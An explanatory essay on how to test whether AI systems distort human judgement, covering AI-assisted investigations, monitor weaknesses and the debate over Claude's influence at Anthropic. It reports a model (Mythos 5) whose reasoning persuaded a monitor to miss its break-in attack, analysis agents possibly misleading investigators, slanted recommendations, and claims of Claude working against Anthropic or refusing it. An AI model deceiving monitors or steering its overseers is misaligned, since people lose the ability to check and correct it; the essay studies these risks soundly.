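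Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the analysis agents lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Their message counts are fairly safe from this problem, since other people can repeat the searches. Their descriptions of what the agents under investigation were thinking are less safe, because the analysis model chose many of the passages that humans read. Still, the team says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

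Anthropic found the same weakness in a case that didn't involve another company's model. It tested whether an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have caught Mythos 5's attack. The monitor missed it because Mythos 5's reasoning had persuaded it, too, that the internet was simulated.

An AI investigator's verdict can also depend on its prior beliefs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the same data but opposite beliefs about questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions. They tried different analyses and tended to report the ones that fitted their prior beliefs. An agent asked to "find out how the assistant misled the board" may do the same.

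Several safeguards reduce these problems, though all of them cost something:

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use another developer's model | An analyst that resembles the system under study | The owner must share confidential records, and models from different developers can still share errors |
| Have people check a random sample | Mistakes hidden in long reports | Slow, and may miss rare mistakes |
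| Plant cases with known answers | An analyst that misses a whole type of case | Planted cases may be easier than real ones |
| Run the analysis twice with opposite instructions | A verdict that follows the investigator's suspicion | Roughly doubles the cost |
| Search for fixed patterns of text first | An analyst that accepts the suspect's explanation | Misses anything in unexpected wording |
| Compare groups instead of reporting one rate | A grader that is too strict or too lenient | Fails if the grader is more lenient with one group |

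Running the analysis twice can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, so a second analysis with another company's model might have cost about as much again.

Checking a sample takes less work, but if a person checks 60 of an AI analyst's findings and all of them are correct, as many as 5 per cent of the rest could still plausibly be wrong. The team also tested its method against known answers. It had reconstructed when the agents took each action, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions for comparison.

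Anthropic's experience supports searching for fixed patterns first. Its original search for break-ins used AI agents to look through about 141,000 transcripts, and it missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Persuasion can't change what a search for web addresses finds, although Claude still made the judgements in the second stage.

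The researchers at Anthropic also trust their AI graders more when they compare two conditions than when they estimate a single rate. If a grader misses half of all harmful actions, true rates of 20 and 40 per cent will appear as 10 and 20 per cent. Both figures are too low, but the second is still twice the first.

### A charge that nothing could refute

An accuser can explain away any evidence against the claim that an AI system has distorted a group's judgement. If the members agree with the system, the accuser can say this shows its influence. If they disagree on some point, the accuser can say the system let them win it so they would feel independent. If they give good reasons, the accuser can say the system supplied them. Defenders of the brainwashing theory did the same with every recruit who left. When the claim is defended this way, the members cannot clear themselves and the accuser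 cannot discover a mistake.

The investigator can avoid this by writing down, before collecting any evidence, which results would make her drop the charge. For the health board, she might drop it if a fresh panel that did its own search for evidence also favoured closure, most board members had recorded the same view before they started using the assistant, and the members' errors didn't tend to favour large hospitals.

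She should also decide in advance how small an effect must be for her to ignore it. If exactly half of each group of 30 managers chose to close the unit, the estimated effect would be zero, but the interval would run from about −25 to 25 points, so she couldn't rule out that the assistant had swayed one manager in five. With 1,000 managers in each group and the same even split, the interval would run from about −4 to 4 points, and she could reasonably conclude that a slant of this kind has little effect on managers like these.

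The same standard should apply to the accuser, who may have used an AI system to prepare the complaint.

Even proof of distortion wouldn't settle whether the unit should close. The assistant might have favoured large hospitals out of habit and still been right in this case. The board would need to look at the safety records again, preferably with members who had not read the assistant's summary.

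## The dispute over whether AI companies are influenced by their own models

An AI company is a harder case than the health board, because its staff build the assistant that advises them and may use it to build the next one. In spring 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon claimed that this had already changed Anthropic, a rival company. He wrote that Anthropic "loves and worships claude", and that Claude to a significant extent runs the company that builds and studies it. *What is Anthropic?*, by thezvi, collects the post and the argument that followed on Twitter.

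roon called this a literal description, but he was less sure about what came next. He wrote that he was "not certain" but would guess that Claude will help screen applicants for cultural fit and write performance reviews, and so "begin to select and shape the people around it". He also said that the phenomenon was partly true of other laboratories, including OpenAI, though strongest at Anthropic. He was worried about a single point of failure, since people crave a moral superior's guidance, like that of the whispering earring.

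Others soon treated the guess as closer to fact. In the same discussion, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson wrote that Claude "will/has start(ed)" picking who gets hired, but gave no evidence that it had.

roon's main evidence was Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave. He said it requires Claude to be a conscientious objector if Anthropic asks for something that conflicts with Claude's understanding of the good. The passages he quoted are weaker than that. They say that Claude doesn't have to comply and should feel free to object. This gives Claude some say over its own work but not over the company's plans, unless Anthropic has no other way to get the work done.

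### The replies

Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who works on Claude's character, denied that any of this was evidence of worship. She thought it reflected a concern that traits learned in training may generalise in humanlike ways, and particular doubts about teaching a model to see itself as a tool. roon agreed and admitted he had a low bar for worship. By his standard, according to thezvi, parents obviously worship their children. Parents also overrule their children, so worshipping Claude in this sense would be compatible with overruling it every day.

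Another Anthropic employee, who posts as jeremy, wrote that he doesn't see Claude as an object of worship, that people at Anthropic don't see it as a supreme moral authority, and that it isn't running the company. He pointed out that monasteries "don't staff a department to catch god lying". He grew up in a "culty environment" and said he almost never senses anything like that at work. roon thanked him and admitted to some poetic flourishes, but still thought Anthropic was setting Claude up as the ultimate arbiter of good.

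Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, found roon's post "fairly accurate" and called the way Anthropic relates to Claude "pretty scary". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed. He accepted that roon's description could be better, but didn't think a description of an organisation has to be one its members would endorse.

The pseudonymous writer j⧉nus made the opposite charge, that Anthropic doesn't love Claude nearly enough. j⧉nus said the company lacks Claude's allegiance and that Claude increasingly works against it, but gave no evidence for this in the exchange. Both charges could be partly right, since engineers might follow Claude's advice about code while managers ignore its objections to how the company treats it.

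Some of these people have an obvious interest in the answer. roon works for a competitor of Anthropic, and a reader commenting on a copy of his post, *What is Anthropic*, suspected him of bias or of writing for clicks. Askell and jeremy work for Anthropic. Shlegeris and Habryka work for neither company, but they offered a judgement without new facts. To get further, we have to ask separately how much Anthropic uses Claude, whether its staff defer to Claude, whether Claude helps choose the staff, and whether the company's decisions favour Claude.

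### How much Anthropic uses Claude

Nobody disputes that Anthropic uses Claude heavily. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. A Chinese press report on the essay, 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May.

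Anthropic published higher figures in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of code contributions in September, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that in April the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly staff costs (excluding pay in shares) for the first time.

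These figures are hard to interpret. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now. If Claude writes exactly 90 per cent of them, she still writes 450 by hand, more than four times as many as before. That is hard to believe, since she now spends more of her time directing and reviewing. Claude's share may be closer to 98 per cent, or the two figures may count different things. Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and that Anthropic admits outsiders haven't verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic also sells Claude as a programmer, so it benefits from reporting large numbers.

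In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Wrongly crediting Claude with a fixed share of human-led work couldn't explain the rise, because the same error would have pushed February's figure above 1 per cent. But the ratings could exaggerate the rise if the model making them changed in between, or if the newer projects are harder to classify.

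Outsiders could check both sets of figures fairly easily. An auditor with access to the codebase's history could count Claude's contributions, and independent researchers could rate a random sample of projects without seeing the model's ratings. Regulatory review of the prospectus is a weaker check. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, may ask a company to substantiate its business claims, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

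Even perfect figures would measure only how much AI companies use their models, not how much the models influence them. A company could have a model do most of its work and still decide for itself what that work is meant to achieve.

### Whether staff defer to it

People go from using Claude to deferring to it when they stop judging what it gives them. In the invented example, if the engineer can read 300 lines carefully in an hour, reviewing a day's code would take her 15 hours. She would have to skim it, check a sample, rely on automatic tests or ask Claude to review its own work. Relying on tests can be sensible, because her trust in Claude doesn't affect whether a program crashes. But tests don't show whether the program was worth writing, or whether a different experiment would have been more useful.

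The experiment on the farm analysts is still the best evidence about that sort of choice, though it didn't test how Anthropic makes decisions. The company's staff know Claude much better than most people do, which might make them quicker to notice its habits or more used to going along with them.

Their denials don't settle the matter, even if sincere, because the analysts didn't notice the slant either. jeremy's detectors presumably respond to reverence and pressure, and an assistant that politely makes a good case for one of two options shows neither. His denial doesn't count against him, though. The department that tries to catch Claude lying is better evidence than a denial, because outsiders could find out what it does and whether managers act on its findings, but an assistant can have a large effect without lying.

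An employee's affection for a model is equally poor evidence that the model has distorted their judgment. A rider may love her horse and still know when it is about to bolt, partly because she has paid it so much attention.

A direct test would randomise Claude's slant in some of Anthropic's smaller decisions. Staff would have to consent beforehand without knowing which decisions were included. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic intends to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. They could run the test if Anthropic let them examine the company's judgement as well as its models.

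### Whether Claude helps choose the staff

roon's guess about hiring is the most important part of his claim, because it describes a feedback loop. Claude would favour applicants who think well of it, and those people would then train the next Claude and hand it more of the hiring.

Claude does have some role in hiring. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) says the company uses Claude to create job descriptions, develop interview questions, draft messages to candidates, analyse hiring data, transcribe interviews and identify people to approach. It says Anthropic doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions. But this guidance dates from July 2025, well before roon's post, and doesn't mention culture interviews or performance reviews.

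Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a nominated employee runs each of Anthropic's culture interviews, using suggested questions but no full script. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Someone who gives the answer Anthropic seems to want may be more willing than most people to switch Claude off. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* adds that the company expects candidates to think critically about it. These accounts don't fit well with the idea that the interviews select for devotion to Claude. However, it isn't publicly known whether Claude wrote any of the suggested questions, whether interviewers use it to compare candidates, or whether it has any part in performance reviews.

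Claude's part in finding candidates could matter more than anything it does at the interview, because nobody interviews a person who never made the list. Suppose half of all suitable candidates are inclined to trust Claude and half are sceptical, and that the trusting ones are 1.2 times as likely to get through a stage of hiring that Claude influences. After *k* such stages,

odds that a new employee trusts Claude = 1 × 1.2^*k*

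With one stage, the odds are 1.2 to 1, so about 55 per cent of new employees trust Claude; with five stages, the odds rise to about 2.5 to 1, or 71 per cent. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82 per cent of its staff had joined in the previous 21 months. If Claude did influence hiring in this way, the effect would have spread through the company quickly.

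A survey that found many admirers of Claude at Anthropic wouldn't prove any of this, because people who admire Claude are more likely to apply there. A better check would be to feed pairs of invented applications, identical except for what they say about Claude, into whatever system finds and sorts candidates. Evaluators could also repeat a search with another company's model and see whom the original search left out. The simplest step would be to check the hiring records for cases where Claude scored, ranked or summarised an applicant. If there were none, and Claude had no part in performance reviews either, roon's guess would be wrong so far, except that Claude might still have influenced the search for candidates.

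### Whether decisions favour Claude

People hold the formal power at Anthropic. Once the company is listed, an entity owned by its seven co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose most of the board. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so a bias in hiring could eventually affect the company's governance. Claude has no vote, but directors may rely on papers it drafted.

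Some of Anthropic's decisions give Claude more resources and more to do. Business Standard reports that the value of Claude's internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Anthropic also wants each version to help build the next, a plan it calls "closing the loop", and thezvi notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. But a company whose staff felt nothing for Claude would make the same decisions if they were profitable. Anthropic has also restricted its models, for example by limiting access to Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, over safety concerns.

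Better evidence would come from decisions where Claude's preferences and Anthropic's interests differ, such as how much to spend on monitoring Claude. Evaluators could ask fresh copies of Claude what they would prefer, and have people who don't use Claude make the same decisions from the original documents. They could then check whether Anthropic's actual decisions are closer to Claude's preferences than those people's decisions are.

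Safety audits are a good place to start looking for this influence. According to the prospectus, Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to automate them, so Claude may help judge whether its successor is safe. If Claude were too lenient, staff could rely on its verdict in good faith when they approved the release. Evaluators could test for leniency by giving Claude the same transcripts under different model names and comparing its verdicts with those of people and another developer's model.

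### The same questions for OpenAI

The discussion produced much less evidence about OpenAI, though roon had included it in his claim. He described its GPT models as shaped like tools, and mentioned a friend who asks GPT the questions she would be embarrassed to ask Claude. His colleague Aidan McLaughlin said that by "tool" he means something that refuses people only when the law or company policy requires it. He found it "a bit terrifying" that Claude is allowed to refuse Anthropic.

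But a model that never refuses can still influence people through what it recommends. Sasha Gusev replied that GPT has clear and reproducible preferences that are just better hidden, citing a small experiment of his own. If he is right, OpenAI's staff could be more exposed to influence than Anthropic's, because few people look for a slant in something they regard as a tool. thezvi also argues that people will turn a tool into an agent because agents are more useful, and then defer to it because they get better results that way.

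One reader of *What is Anthropic* preferred OpenAI's approach for a different reason. OpenAI has a process for updating the rules for its models and keeps a record of the changes, so people can debate a rule and then follow it even if they disagree. This makes it easier to see what OpenAI wants from its models, but it doesn't show how much the company relies on those models' judgement.

The checks proposed for Anthropic would work just as well at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, and comparing the results would make them more informative. If every company's model writes nearly all of that company's code, affection for Claude can't be the main reason Anthropic uses it so much. If the companies rely on their models equally but only Anthropic's decisions favour its own model, roon's claim would look much stronger.
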